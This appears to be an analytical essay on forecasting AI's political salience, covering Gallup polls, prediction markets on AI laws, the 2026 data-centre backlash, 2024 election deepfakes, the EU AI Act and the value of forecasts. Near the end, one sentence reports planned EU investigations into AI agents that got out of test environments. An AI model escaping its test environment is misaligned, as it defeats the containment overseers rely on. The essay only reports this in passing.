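| Measured on 8 May 2026 | 3.1 |

METR, which measures time horizons, published the last figure, for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, before the survey closed. The public's forecast was already too low. For the experts to be right, the record would have to grow by only about 10% in the remaining seven months, after doubling in under three weeks. The experts also expected a time horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the superforecasters expected it by 2028.

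The experts' forecast was off by a large margin, but it got the direction right and did much better than a forecast of no change. The panel included no question about salience that would allow a comparison like AI Digest's.

### Technology in Gallup's poll since then

So far, Gallup's 2026 figures again support the no-change forecast, though some of the other answers changed a great deal in the same months.

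| 2026 | Computers or technology | Abortion | War in the Middle East | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | under 0.5% | under 0.5% | 1% | 10% |
| February | under 0.5% | 1% | under 0.5% | 20% |
| March | under 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| April | 1% | under 0.5% | 8% | 11% |
| May | under 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 8% |
| June | under 0.5% | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| July | under 0.5% | 1% | 3% | 12% |
| August | 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
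| September | 1% | 1% | 7% | 10% |

The movement between "under 0.5%" and 1% is mostly noise. Gallup interviewed 1,200 adults in July, and after weighting, about three of them named computers or technology. A reading of 1% would be about twelve people. Gallup's figure for technology was below 0.5% in November 2025 and 1% in December, so its range has not changed since the survey ended.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, forecast that the Gallup figure for December 2026 would be 2%. She gave it a 20% chance of being below 1% and a 20% chance of being above 7%. Her 2025 forecasts had been somewhat too high for salience and much too low for revenue, and she raised her revenue forecast to $110 billion. She calls the Gallup figure an awkward measure and would prefer something like the median rank that people give AI among all issues, but she knows of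 no regular poll that measures this.

Gallup's own table can't provide that rank. In September, it listed eighteen problems above 1% and sixteen, including technology, tied at 1%. If only about twelve more people in the sample had named technology, its share would have risen by one point, which would have moved it from joint nineteenth to joint fourteenth.

People who forecast further ahead expect a much larger rise. In June 2025, Metaculus opened a question on what percentage of Americans will name AI or technology in January 2028. The estimate was 19.3% in August 2025 (Metaculus, *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology*, 2025) and 11.7% by July 2026. The later figure pools 96 forecasters rather than 136, so some of the fall may come from a change in who was counted. Users argued for a lower figure because the public cares mainly about the economy,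 immigration and government, technology had stayed below 0.5% despite three years of rapid progress, and even the biggest issues score low.

An estimate of 11.7% is still very high. In September 2026, only complaints about the government (30%) and the cost of living (13%) were above it. Concern about war in the Middle East rose from under 0.5% to 8% in two months as the war with Iran began, but had fallen back to 3% by July. AI would need a shock of at least that size, close enough to January 2028 that the effect had not yet faded.

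Agenda-setting research gives some reason to allow for such a shock, since attention tends to stay flat and then jump. A forecaster who expects such jumps will give some probability to very high figures, as Cotra did with her 20% chance of more than 7%, and one quiet year can't show that this was a mistake. The quiet year counts more against a median of 2%, which implies that the figure is as likely to be above 2% as below it. So far the figure has not reached 2% in any month of the Gallup data above. In February 2025, on a question that a Harvard student group on AI safety contributed to Metaculus, ten forecasters put the 2025 figure at 1.24% (Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* (2025)). That was closer than the survey's median, but its error was still at least 2.5 times that of a forecast of no change.

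Chris McGuire goes further than the Metaculus forecasters in *The Coming AI Backlash*, predicting that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. He concedes that the issue doesn't appear in Gallup's latest tracking poll, and he doesn't say how to measure importance. Measured by Gallup's question, the prediction would probably require a thirtyfold rise in mentions of AI, but it might come true if measured by campaign spending.

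### AI against abortion

Manifold has a market on almost exactly that ambiguity, *In 2028, will AI be at least as big a political issue*, which compares AI with abortion in American politics. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, will settle it by his own judgement, based on how much people talk about each issue in elections, how much money goes to interest groups, and the general political conversation. In March 2026, about 2,600 people had traded on it, and the price was 83%.

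Other traders bet on the same idea under different settlement rules. In September 2024, Manifold's *Will AI be among the top 5 most important issues for voters* listed the judgement version at 53% and a version settled by Gallup's poll at 54%. By February 2026, the judgement version was at 80%, one settled by funding was at 77% and the Gallup version was at 67%. Traders' confidence that AI would be a big political issue had grown much faster than their confidence that voters would say so in Gallup's poll.

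The Gallup version is easier to satisfy than it sounds, because AI only has to rank at least as high as abortion. Abortion has fallen so far that technology matched or exceeded it in four of the nine months in the table, based on Gallup's rounded figures. If 2028 looks like 2026, the question could resolve Yes with 1% of Americans naming technology. The 67% price is therefore not a forecast that AI will be a leading concern.

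Alexander already seems persuaded that AI is a bigger political issue than abortion. In 2023 he gave this only a 20% chance of happening by 2028, but in December 2025 he wrote that it was already true if a recent survey was to be taken seriously. A trader copied the passage to Manifold, where another trader objected that people may pick AI from a list because it sounds important, and that an open question might give a different answer. This is a good objection, since the 2009 experiment on the wording of Gallup's question found large differences between versions. Abortion also has single-issue voters, as one comment on the market points out, while AI has few.

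### Prices on AI laws

Questions about legislation resolve more clearly, so forecasts on them can be scored. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had to decide on SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* listed a 75% chance of a veto and a 26% chance that the bill would become law. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of it becoming law at 23%. Newsom vetoed the bill, and Manifold settled its copy of the Metaculus question as No.

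The next year was harder to forecast. In June 2025, Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* stood at 47%, and a related market on New York stood at 24%. Newsom signed SB 53, a transparency law for frontier model developers, on 29 September (Office of Governor Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025), and Manifold resolved the California market as Yes. New York also enacted a frontier model law that year.

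| Question | Traders' probability | Result | Traders' Brier score | Score for "no law" at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 becomes law | 26% | No | 0.07 | 0 |
| California AI safety law in 2025 | 47% | Yes | 0.28 | 1 |
| New York AI safety law in 2025 | 24% | Yes, if the frontier law counts | 0.58 | 1 |
| Average | | | 0.31 | 0.67 |

The traders beat the no-change forecast but did worse than a constant 50% forecast. Three questions are far too few to judge them by, and the markets were small. Only about a dozen people had traded on the California question by June. Traders on SB 1047 also had an advantage, since legislators had already passed the bill and only the governor's decision remained.

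Forecasting no change worked much better for Congress than for the states. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* resolved No after the Senate removed the proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws. Polymarket's question on whether the United States would enact an AI safety bill in 2025 also resolved No, according to Orrery, a site that tracks prediction markets. Congress did pass a law against some deepfakes that year, but it evidently didn't count as an AI safety bill. The difference between Congress and the states fits the theory that institutions with more friction change less often.

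Such questions need carefully written rules. A later market on Manifold asks whether federal preemption of state AI laws will pass by 3 January 2027. Its creator decided that a narrow clause protecting developers from some state laws would count, but a federal law that merely conflicts with state rules would not. In November 2025 the creator added that an executive order wouldn't count, three weeks before President Trump signed one. Without that clarification, traders who had bet on an order would have had a strong case for being paid.

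Other traders bet on how the State of AI Report would grade its own forecast that Trump would issue an unconstitutional order against state AI laws. In April 2026, Manifold's *SOAI#10* stood at 82%. One trader justified buying by pointing out that Trump had signed the order, but the forecast also said the order would be unconstitutional. Benaich's team graded the forecast as partial, while the market's rules allow only Yes or No. If the market resolves No, the April price has a Brier score of 0.67. If the creator resolves it at 50% instead, the price was 32 points too high.

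Good Judgment Open asked whether a court would block any part of SB 53 by 10 October 2026, also counting a settlement that stopped enforcement. In February 2026, the crowd forecast was about 72%. The administration's preemption theory had seemed the most likely basis for such an order, but no court had ruled on it by the end of November. If no court acted on other grounds either, the forecast's Brier score is 0.52.

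One Good Judgment Open question comes close to forecasting, under firm rules, whether an issue will become prominent. It asked whether supporters of an OpenAI-backed California ballot measure on companion chatbots would collect enough signatures in 2026 to make it eligible for the ballot. Reaching the ballot would make chatbots an issue for voters, however they then voted. California's secretary of state had to confirm the signatures, and an extension of the deadline into 2027 would resolve the question as No.

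## Three case histories

While forecasters on Good Judgment Open were estimating the odds that a chatbot measure would reach California's ballot, campaigners elsewhere were getting measures about data centres, the buildings that house AI's computers, onto local ballots. On 3 November 2026 voters decided 41 local contests about data centres. Some forecasters had predicted that fight. Before 2024, many had also predicted election deepfakes but were wrong about their effect. The officials who drafted the EU's AI Act in 2021 did not foresee that general-purpose models would become its most disputed subject.

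Three case histories can't show how often forecasts are right, because whoever picks them already knows how they ended. People mostly remember the warnings that came true, just as they remember the technologies that survived Gartner's hype cycle, and a critic could as easily collect famous misses. Case histories are more useful for checking what evidence a forecaster had a year ahead and which parts of what happened could not have been predicted from it.

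### Data centres in the 2026 midterms

Benaich's team forecast that opposition to data centres would become a major campaign issue and sway the elections. The team had to grade this forecast before anyone voted, so the election results are new evidence on both parts. Whether data centres were a major issue depends on the measure.

| Measure | Result | A major issue? |
|---|---|---|
| Exit polls: how much data centres mattered to the vote | Over half of voters called them a major factor | Yes |
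| NBC News poll in October: the most important issue facing the country | 3% said data centres | No |
| Cygnal poll after the election: what drove the vote | 1% said AI, the lowest of the options | No |
| Television advertising | Over $380 million on ads that mentioned data centres | Yes |
| Local ballots | Opponents won 40 of 41 contests | Yes, in those places |

The first three results are compatible. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) gives the exit poll figure and adds that data centres were not the most crucial issue. Voters who rate issues separately can call prices, health care and data centres all major factors, but the October poll, which Christian Britschgi discussed in the libertarian magazine Reason, asked for the single most important issue. If 55 voters in 100 are angry about data centres and 52 of those are angrier about something else, a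 poll that has voters rate each issue will show 55% and one that asks for their top issue will show 3%.

Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, reported the 1% figure at a webinar described in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). Cygnal also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, and respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. So people wanted action on an issue that had hardly affected their vote.

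Single-answer polls may also count some of the anger about data centres as concern about something else. Britschgi points out that voters' main worry about data centres is higher electricity prices, and that a plurality in the NBC poll named the cost of living as their top concern. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) likewise reports that voters were most concerned with economics. Someone who blames a nearby data centre for a higher electricity bill would probably count as worried about prices in both polls.

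The ballot results took a few days to settle. The day after the election, Britschgi reported that opponents of data centres had won 39 of the 41 contests. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), a later tally from the elections site Ballotpedia, gives them 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centres. Voters elsewhere approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres, including five complete bans, and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them.

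Some campaigners reported 47 contests instead. Opponents also won all six local votes held earlier in 2026, which would bring their record for the year to 46 of 47. *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026) says that all but one of 47 moratoriums passed, and later that 44 of 47 did. Neither can be right on Ballotpedia's count, because opponents won 13 of the November contests by defeating a measure.

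The 40 out of 41 result is weak evidence of how much attention data centres got nationally, because these contests took place where a local fight had already started. Slade and colleagues count 265,967 votes in them, 77% for restrictions, whereas more than 100 million Americans voted in the previous midterms. The contests are better evidence of how people vote when asked directly about a data centre, and those results agree with national polls. University of Massachusetts researchers report in *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) that in August 65% of Americans opposed construction in their own community, as did 52% of Republicans.

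Spending on advertising shows how late the issue took off. According to MediaPost's *Politicians Ramp Up Ad Spend Against Candidates Supporting Data Centers* (2026), the research firm AdImpact had found only $7.6 million of television advertising on data centres by early September. On 31 October, Otterbein and Thompson (2026) reported $173 million in *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war*. After the vote, ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press story, gave AdImpact's total as more than $380 million, with Democrats outspending Republicans by more than three to one. Spending can hardly have doubled in the few days before the vote, so the last two figures probably rest on different rules for what counts as a data centre ad.

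Other counts show a similar pattern. Greenwood (2026), in *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads*, reported in late September that more than 700 candidates had run digital ads about data centres. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the large technology companies, found in *The AI Election* (2026) that 136 races for Congress or governor had advertising on technology and AI, compared with two ads that mentioned Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. The group says this would have shocked "political pundits and tech watchdogs even in January."

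A forecaster in November 2025 could therefore have predicted that data centres would become a bigger issue, but not how big. They had featured in Virginia's race for governor and in Georgia, where Democrats had just won two seats on the utility regulator by wide margins after a campaign about electricity bills. These races were good reason to expect the issue to spread to states with high bills and many projects. But in April 2026 hardly any senior congressional staff expected it to be among voters' top three, and in early September the advertising figures still looked small. A forecast of "more than $100 million in ads" would have seemed reckless until about two months before the vote.

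### Whether data centres changed who won

The other half of the forecast, that the backlash would sway the elections, is an outcome forecast, so it has to be compared with what would have happened anyway. Democrats won a landslide. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, put them at 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats with some races uncalled. Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, thinks the issue mattered a great deal but concedes that high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm swing against the president's party all pointed to a Democratic win, though few people predicted its scale. The president's party had lost House seats in 18 of the 20 midterms from 1946 to 2022, so a forecaster could have predicted Republican losses without knowing anything about data centres.

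Much of the evidence that data centres added to the losses lacks a comparison. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known by the next day to have lost had records that its scorecard rated as favourable to AI. But it doesn't give the ratings of the Republicans who kept their seats. If 170 of 200 House Republicans had such records, we would expect about 13 of 15 losers to have them even if the records had no effect on the results. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026), citing the campaign group Climate Power, reports a Hart Research exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters. That lead also needs a comparison, since Knox found Democrats ahead on almost every issue that year.

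The most careful test comes from Humans First, a conservative group concerned with AI safety, which compared 1,540 counties in 16 states. Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026) describes the group's memo. Counties with large data centres moved 2.2 percentage points further towards Democrats than other counties in the same states, and the pattern appeared in 14 of the 16 states. In counties that Donald Trump had won by at least 20 points in 2024, the gap was 2.1 points.

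The memo warns that this is an association. Companies choose sites for their power, land and tax treatment, and the counties they choose may have been changing politically for other reasons. In strongly Republican counties where a project was only proposed, the group found a gap of 1.1 points after adjusting for past votes, population, race and recent trends. Fox News gives no adjusted figure for counties that already have data centres.

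Another figure in the memo suggests the 2.1-point gap is too large to be the effect of data centres alone. In strongly Republican counties with data centres, Republican vote totals fell 1.1% further than in comparable counties, while Democratic totals showed no significant change. Take a county that Republicans would otherwise have won by 6,000 votes to 4,000:

Republican votes after a 1.1% fall: 6,000 × 0.989 = 5,934  
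New margin: (5,934 − 4,000) ÷ 9,934 = 19.5 points, down from 20

The missing Republican votes account for about half a point of the 2.1-point gap. To explain the rest, Democratic votes would have had to rise by about 3%, which the memo did not clearly find, so some of the gap probably reflects other differences between the counties. If Republicans did lose votes there over data centres, most of the loss seems to have come from supporters staying at home rather than changing sides. That fits the exit polls, in which most Republicans opposed having a data centre in their area but still voted Republican.

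County comparisons can also miss an effect. A voter with no data centre nearby may still have voted against Republicans because electricity had become more expensive across the region, and comparing neighbouring counties would not show that.

Advertising gives the most direct evidence against the forecast. According to Britschgi, Democrats who led their advertising with data centres tended to do worse than those who didn't, though his only source is a post on X. Operatives from both parties had already told the *New York Post* that the message was performing poorly.

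Britschgi's explanation is that nearly every candidate had turned against data centres, so running against them no longer set a Democrat apart. Two examples give this some support. In Wisconsin, David Crowley, a Democrat, first opposed a moratorium and then backed one under pressure from his Republican opponent. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, became more sceptical of data centres as the vote approached, but still lost. Another explanation is that candidates choose their message to suit their race. A Democrat in a difficult district may campaign against data centres because the usual themes aren't working, and would have done badly with any advertising.

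One could separate these explanations by comparing races in which both candidates opposed data centres with races in which only one did. If Britschgi is right, the advertising should have helped where only the Democrat was opposed. If struggling candidates simply took up the issue, they should have done poorly in both groups, after adjusting for how each district usually votes.

This evidence makes a modest local effect plausible, but nobody has shown that data centres changed control of Congress. The effect may have been larger in some races. Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat elected Texas agriculture commissioner since 1986, told the Associated Press that his pledge to fight data centres was critical to his win, although winning candidates are poor judges of why they won.

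The issue had a clearer effect on what the winners had promised. Data Center Watch, a project of an AI security consultancy, found that 32 of 34 winning candidates for governor supported stronger regulation or restrictions, and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. If both parties adopt the popular position, an issue can change policy without changing who wins. So "the next governors will favour tougher rules on data centres" would have been a better outcome forecast than "data centres will sway the elections", and more useful to someone planning to build a data centre.

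### Election deepfakes in 2024

With data centres, forecasters identified the issue and may have overstated its effect on votes. With election deepfakes, the overstatement is much clearer.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report*, published in January 2024, found that the 1,490 experts it surveyed ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the following two years, ahead of extreme weather. Asked separately what was most likely to cause a global crisis in 2024, 53% chose AI-generated misinformation and disinformation. The Forum expected close to three billion people to vote in those two years, in countries including India, Indonesia, Mexico, Britain and the United States, and warned that false content could undermine the legitimacy of newly elected governments.

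Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake audio recording circulated in which the leader of a liberal party seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a call in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged them not to vote in the state's primary.

The warning was a very good issue forecast. Within weeks the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that calls with AI-generated voices were illegal without the recipient's consent, and twenty technology companies signed an agreement in Munich to combat deceptive AI content in elections. By November about twenty US states had laws on deepfakes in campaigns.

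The predicted damage is much harder to find. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (December 2024), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in *Wired* magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections and found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. Some were openly labelled. One candidate who had lost his voice used a clone of it to speak to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI newsreaders to avoid government reprisals.

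For the deceptive half, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making similar content without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. In each case it was no more than a few hundred dollars. They concluded that the cost of production had not been limiting misinformation. People accept false stories that fit what they already believe, so a crude edit works as well as a good deepfake.

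In May 2024 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found signs of AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections held since January 2023 or due in 2024. In September it reported 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. After the American election it reported no evidence that AI-enabled disinformation had measurably altered the result, although false content had intensified existing arguments and contributed to other disinformation.

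These reviews can't show that deepfakes changed no votes. *Wired*'s database contains what journalists noticed, so it misses recordings that spread only in private messages, and neither review measured how voters responded. The institute itself said there was too little data to be sure. Kapoor and Narayanan were also already known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. But the Forum's experts had ranked the danger above every other global risk, and an effect too small to detect would still be much smaller than they forecast.

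Romania is the strongest counterexample, but a weak one. In December 2024, its constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after the authorities released intelligence about coordinated promotion of one candidate on TikTok. Misinformation experts could reasonably claim they were right about the wider risk, but the main allegation concerned networks of accounts and undeclared payments, not deepfakes.

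The limited effect was foreseeable too. The economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow had calculated that a single fake news article would have needed to be as persuasive as 36 television advertisements to change the result of the 2016 American election. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on voters' choices in American general elections was zero. In October 2023, three months before the Forum's ranking, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about generative AI were overblown, because most people see little misinformation and those who want it already have plenty.

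At the end of 2023, the new technology, the crowded election calendar and the Slovak recording all suggested that deepfakes would be widely discussed. But decades of research on persuasion suggested that they would change few votes. Most of the warnings used only the first kind of evidence. This is an easy mistake to make, because a vivid example like a fake recording days before a vote makes both the attention and the harm seem likely.

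Elections in 2025 did not change the picture much, but they showed more politicians using AI fakes themselves. In Ireland, a fabricated news bulletin showing Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the presidential race circulated days before the October vote, which she won with 63%. In the Netherlands that month, Geert Wilders apologised after two of his party's members of parliament turned out to be behind a Facebook page that published AI-generated images of a rival. The campaign arm of Republican senators released a video of a fake Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, speaking words he had said to a reporter. Such a video is hard to place in Kapoor and Narayanan's division between deceptive and non-deceptive uses, because the quotation was genuine and the label visible, but Schumer never gave the performance shown.

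In the 2026 American midterms, arguments about AI's role in the result were mostly about data centres. According to Mills's account, the panellists at the webinar on how AI had shaped the elections, held a week after the vote, discussed data centres, jobs, the industry's money and regulation, but not deepfakes. This is weak evidence that deepfakes had little effect, because the panel was mainly interested in policy. It is better evidence that deepfakes had dropped down the list of people's worries, two years after experts put them first.

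A federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes in August 2025. Most deepfake legislation responded to a different harm. The federal law of May 2025 covers intimate images, as does the Minnesota ban that xAI challenged. Criminals have also used deepfakes for fraud, as when they took about $25 million from the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering firm, through a video call full of deepfaked colleagues. A forecast that deepfakes would be a leading subject for legislators would have been right in 2024, 2025 and 2026, but it would have been less accurate if it had given elections as the reason.

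### General-purpose AI in the EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 and wanted it to outlast changes in technology. The proposal classified AI systems by what they were for. Software that screens job applicants would count as high-risk and have to meet a long list of requirements, while a chatbot would mainly have to let people know they were talking to a machine. This classification depended on each system having an intended purpose. A model that can write a poem, screen a CV and explain a diagnosis has no single purpose, and the proposal did not mention such models. The Commission could add uses to the high-risk list later, but only within areas already on it, such as employment or law enforcement.

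| Date | Text | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | Not mentioned |
| November 2021 | Draft by Slovenia, then chairing the Council of member states | Named, but left outside the rules until someone gives the system a regulated purpose |
| December 2022 | Council's position | Some high-risk duties for systems that could have high-risk uses, with the details left to a later act |
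| June 2023 | European Parliament's position | Specific duties for makers of "foundation models", including a summary of copyrighted training data |
| December 2023 | Political agreement | Duties for every general-purpose model, and stricter ones for those with "systemic risk" |

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before ministers adopted the Council's position on the Act. Their text already covered general-purpose AI, but ChatGPT turned a technical point about intended purposes into the subject of the final negotiations. Like a focusing event, it came to the attention of the public and most officials at about the same time, and the Act was already open for amendment.

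Over the following year, the move from attention to law met resistance. After the Parliament voted for its version by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, the governments of France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper in November 2023 that rejected binding rules for foundation models in favour of codes of conduct. France and Germany had young companies building such models, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The negotiators agreed on binding rules in December, after more than thirty hours of talks. At the start of that month, a forecaster who knew exactly how prominent the issue was could still have put the chance of binding rules at about half.

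The agreement divides models by the computing power used to train them. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the Commission can also designate smaller ones. Makers of these models must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. No model had come close to this figure when the Commission made its proposal. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations.

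How soon some company would pass the threshold was a question that a trend line could answer. OpenAI had estimated in 2018 that the computing power in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months:

Increase needed: 10²⁵ ÷ (3.14 × 10²³) ≈ 32, or five doublings  
Time needed: 5 × 3.4 = 17 months after GPT-3's publication in May 2020

This gives October 2021. GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, finished training in August 2022, so the trend line would have been about ten months too early. That is a good result for such a simple method, but it doesn't help predict whether legislators would care. No one in 2021 would have known to ask about 10²⁵ either, because the negotiators didn't choose that number until the end of 2023.

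The Commission did not foresee that general-purpose AI would become an issue, but others did. GPT-3 had been public for almost a year when the Commission published its proposal. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, urged legislators to cover general-purpose systems, and in August Stanford researchers published a report that gave "foundation models" their name. The Slovenian draft followed in November. A careful reader of these documents could have forecast, a year before ChatGPT, that the final Act would say something about general-purpose AI.

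It would have been much harder to forecast that these models would get their own chapter, with a compute threshold and fines. The Slovenian draft was meant to spare the makers of such systems, so a forecaster who assumed no change from that text would have predicted an exemption. The launch of ChatGPT, which drew an estimated 100 million users in two months, changed the outcome. In November 2021, nobody outside OpenAI could have predicted when that launch would happen, and OpenAI's own staff have said they did not expect the response.

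So a year ahead there was good evidence about the technology, fair evidence that the issue existed, and poor evidence about how important it would become or how it would be settled. A policy team that had noted the gap in the proposal would still have been better prepared than one that assumed intended purpose would cover everything. It could have drafted an amendment before anyone knew when it would be needed, as Kingdon recommends in his account of policy windows.

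Makers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models itself, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). Most of the rules on high-risk uses, the core of the 2021 proposal, were also due to apply on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until August 2028.

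Companies now also face the question of whether the Act applies to their tests, which the original drafters did not have in mind. In December 2026 the Commission was planning investigations into agents that got out of test environments, but the Act exempts research and testing done before a product goes on the market. According to The Next Web's October report on the inquiries, some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the companies' tests.

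## Which kind of forecast helps whom

In 2021 the European Commission's drafters had a long list of high-risk uses for AI. A vague warning about models with no fixed use would probably have helped them more than an accurate forecast about any item on the list. Economists define the value of information as how much better people can expect to do if they learn something before they decide. By that definition, even an accurate forecast has no value if it can't change any decision.

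### What a forecast is worth

Suppose a chatbot company can spend 1 to prepare for a new law, which saves it 4 if the law passes. If the chance of the law passing is p, preparing gains the company 4p − 1 on average, so it is worthwhile when p is above 0.25.

Suppose the company gives a subject a 20% chance of leading to a law, and an issue scan leads it to raise that estimate to 50%. It would have done nothing at 20%, but at 50% it prepares and expects to gain 1, so the scan was worth 1. If the company already gives a bill a 50% chance of passing, it is preparing anyway and expects to gain 1. With perfect foresight it would prepare only if the bill was going to pass, which would gain 3 half the time and nothing the other half, or 1.5 on average. Perfect foresight is therefore worth only 0.5.

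This comparison overstates the scan's value because it counts only the case in which the scan found something. If 20% was a sensible starting estimate, a scan that sometimes raises it to 50% must lower it at other times. It might raise it to 50% one time in three and lower it to 5% the rest of the time, which averages 20%. The company then gains 1 a third of the time, so the scan is worth 0.33 on that subject, less than perfect foresight about the bill would be. But a scan can cover many subjects, and one that covered ten like this would be worth 3.3.

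Different starting probabilities would reverse the original order. If the company had put the subject at 30% before the scan raised it to 60%, it would already have been preparing, so the scan would gain it nothing. If the bill had started at 25%, perfect foresight would be worth 0.75, the maximum in this example.

| Chance of the law before any forecast | Expected gain with no forecast | Expected gain with perfect foresight | Value of perfect foresight |
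|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2.60 | 2.70 | 0.10 |

A better score doesn't always make an imperfect forecast more valuable. Suppose a forecaster can divide bills with a 50% chance of passing into a group that passes 70% of the time and a group that passes 30% of the time. The average Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.21, but the company should still prepare for both groups, so the improvement has no value to it.

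### Who can still change what

The threshold in the example is the cost of preparing divided by what preparing saves, and it varies widely between users. A research funder might spend 1 on a small programme that would be worth 20 if its subject became important. Any probability above 5% justifies the grant, so a list of unlikely subjects is useful even if most of them never become important. Issue forecasts also suit the funder because researchers take years to train, so the funder has to act while the subject is still obscure.

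Outcome forecasts can still help a funder choose a subject. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants expected AI systems to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years. In *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated and We Should Stop*, the institute's chief executive reports that this played a role when Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, invited proposals for better benchmarks. (Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also funds the institute.)

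David Collingridge described a problem for regulators in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can shape it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. Once the harm is plain, companies and users depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Cremer and Whittlestone make the same point about AI in *Artificial Canaries* (2024). They suggest concentrating on applications close enough to release that governments can influence them, but whose effects have not yet appeared.

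Suppose controlling a technology early costs 1, controlling it late costs 3, and either prevents a harm of 4 that has probability p. Acting early gains 4p − 1 on average. Waiting until the harm is certain gains 1 if the harm comes and nothing otherwise, or p on average. Acting early is therefore better whenever p is above one third. At 50%, it gains 1 on average, against 0.5 for waiting. A regulator in this position can act on a rough forecast, provided it arrives in time. For general-purpose AI, that meant years ahead, because more than four years passed between the Commission's proposal and the first legal duties for the makers of such models.

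Regulators may also need help deciding what to look at. *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, by a former UK Treasury adviser who now runs the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, describes senior officials who often don't know which risks deserve their attention. People building AI forecasting tools similarly reported that their users wanted good questions more than probabilities. The Swift Centre runs workshops for government teams, so its director has an interest in this conclusion. However, the conclusion matches what happened with the AI Act.

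Once a regulator has chosen a risk to address, it needs to know what a rule would do. The institute's chief executive says that forecasts of a policy's effects are often the most helpful kind for decision-makers. They are also easy to misread. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes asking Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, for the chance of an AI disaster costing more than $1 billion if Congress did or did not pause the training of the most advanced models in 2026. The model answered 62% with a pause and 8% without one. It gave the pause only a 1.5% chance, and it reasoned that such a law would almost certainly follow a terrible shock, which would also make the damage more likely. A legislator who saw only the 62% and 8% might conclude that a pause causes disasters.

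FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, thinks this confusion mostly disappears when one person is deciding, supplies the relevant facts, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. A funder considering a grant application meets all four conditions. A legislature usually doesn't meet the first and often doesn't meet others, so forecasts of effects may be least trustworthy for the people who most want them.

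Companies have less influence over the law than regulators do, but they can change their products, and to do that they usually need forecasts of how an issue will be settled. In January 2026, a forecast that chatbots and children would be a leading issue was enough reason to hire a lawyer but not to build an age-verification system, which only some of the proposed laws would have required.

For a data centre developer, by contrast, knowing the result of a local vote in advance would have added almost nothing in November 2026. Opponents won 40 of the 41 local contests that month, so a developer who knew that a site would face a vote could already plan for defeat. A forecast a year earlier of which counties would start a fight would have been far more useful, because the developer could still have chosen another site.

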